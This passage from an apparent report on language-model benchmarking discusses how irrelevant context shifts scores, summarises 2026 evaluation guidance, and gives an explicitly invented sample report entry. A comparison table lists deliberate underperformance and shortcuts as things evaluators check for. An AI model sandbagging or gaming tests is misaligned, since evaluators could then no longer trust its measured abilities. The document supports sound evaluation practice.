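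Smaller tests can still be useful, though they are less precise. Wang and colleagues cut six benchmarks from 28,659 questions to 858 by using a published selection of the most informative ones. If the result changes on one question in ten, 858 questions are enough to reliably detect an average shift of about 3 points, but not a shift of 1 point. Not every evaluator needs to test every context. A benchmark's maintainers could publish one score without added context and one with a standard page of irrelevant rules, and leave tests of particular system prompts to the companies that use them.

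For an evaluator who can't afford even that, stating the configuration costs almost nothing.

### The strongest models barely change

Adding irrelevant text often has little effect on a model's average score. Pseudo-words hardly changed GPT-5.5's average scores, and Gemini 3 Flash lost little accuracy when Shakespeare text came before the questions. A reader who only wants to know whether a model scores nearer 60% or 90% can usually rely on the score measured without added text.

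Small changes matter more when the leading models have similar scores. On MMLU, all seven of Wang and colleagues' systems scored between about 92% and 96%, so a loss of 2 points could move a model from the top of the list to the middle. A stable average can also hide changes in individual answers, which INS and WTD are designed to measure. Anthropic evidently thought a 3% drop on one evaluation was serious enough to withdraw a change within days.

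If a new model's answers stay the same in every context, a report can include that result in one line, and buyers would have good reason to value it.

### What current guidance recommends

Several organizations published guidance on evaluations in 2026. In January, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, draft guidance on automated benchmarks. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, divides the recommended practices into choosing goals and benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. In a companion report, AI 800-3, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend statistical models that separate the sources of variation in a score and estimate each question's difficulty. These models belong to the same family as the one Wang and colleagues fitted.

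In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, built on the NIST draft with *Best Practice* (2026). The document is meant for outside evaluators and covers the setup in most detail. It warns against adjusting prompts on the questions used for the final score. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for adjustments and the rest for the final test.

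| Topic | OpenAI | International Network |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration to record | Model, reasoning setting, tools, surrounding software, safeguards, budget | Model version, provider, prompt templates, settings, scoring, version of the test code |
| Realistic conditions | For its own models, at least one baseline through Codex, its coding agent | Prompts and tasks close to real use, as far as practical |
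| Uncertainty | How far the result supports the broader claim | Standard errors or intervals, several runs per question |
| Checks on validity | Refusals, leaked answers, broken questions, shortcuts, deliberate underperformance | Reading transcripts for format errors, misread instructions, refusals and shortcuts |

Both lists would have helped with the cases above. Recording the prompt would have shown that PayPal's 0% and 73% came from different configurations, and reading the replies would have shown the format errors. The International Network also recommends choosing statistics to suit the purpose, such as average accuracy to describe typical performance and worst-case figures to assess risk.

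Neither list includes running the same questions with and without irrelevant text. An evaluator could follow all of this advice, test a model under one realistic system prompt, and still not know how much that prompt changed the score. NIST may be moving toward tests that fit a particular use. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026), a draft that NIST released in August gives organizations a method for building their own evaluations instead of relying on standard ones.

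### A sample report entry

An entry for the customer-service developer could fit on one page. All the details and numbers here are invented. The configuration comes first:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date of test | December 1, 2026 |
| Model and access | Model A, version of October 12, 2026, through the developer's API |
| Settings | Medium reasoning effort, temperature 1.0, up to 16,000 tokens per reply, no tools |
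| Questions | 1,000 word problems about prices and quantities, each with one correct number |
| Template | The benchmark's own, published in full, the same in every condition |
| Baseline | No system prompt |
| Relevant context | A guide to percentages, discounts and units |
| Irrelevant context | Rules on greetings, refunds and delivery dates |
| Mixed context | Half of each, in alternating paragraphs |
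| Neutral control | Ordinary text on an unrelated subject |
| Length and position | 700 tokens for every added text, in the system prompt |
| Runs and scoring | Five runs per condition; a question counts as right if at least three of its answers are right |
| Grading | A program extracts the number, and a second model checks replies that it can't read |

The results follow, with 95% intervals for the changes:

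| Condition | Accuracy | Change in points | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80.0% | | | |
| Baseline, repeated | 80.0% | 0.0 (−1.0 to +1.0) | 12 | 12 |
| Relevant context | 84.0% | +4.0 (+2.2 to +5.8) | 22 | 62 |
| Mixed context | 82.0% | +2.0 (+0.3 to +3.7) | 30 | 50 |
| Irrelevant context | 79.0% | −1.0 (−2.5 to +0.5) | 35 | 25 |
| Neutral control | 79.0% | −1.0 (−2.4 to +0.4) | 30 | 20 |
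| Product's chat window | 77.0% | −3.0 (−4.9 to −1.1) | 61 | 31 |

The intervals are calculated from the flips using Miller's formula for paired differences. Running the baseline again produced 24 flips, which indicates how many to expect from chance. Adding the irrelevant rules to the prompt produced 60, so the rules changed some answers even though the interval for the average change includes zero. The neutral text produced 50, so much of the effect may come from adding any text.

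The chat window scored 3 points below the baseline, more than the irrelevant rules can account for. The entry doesn't show why. The product might use a longer system prompt, a different reasoning setting or another version of the model, and its developer would have to test these one at a time to find out. Someone choosing between products can use the 77% score without knowing the cause.
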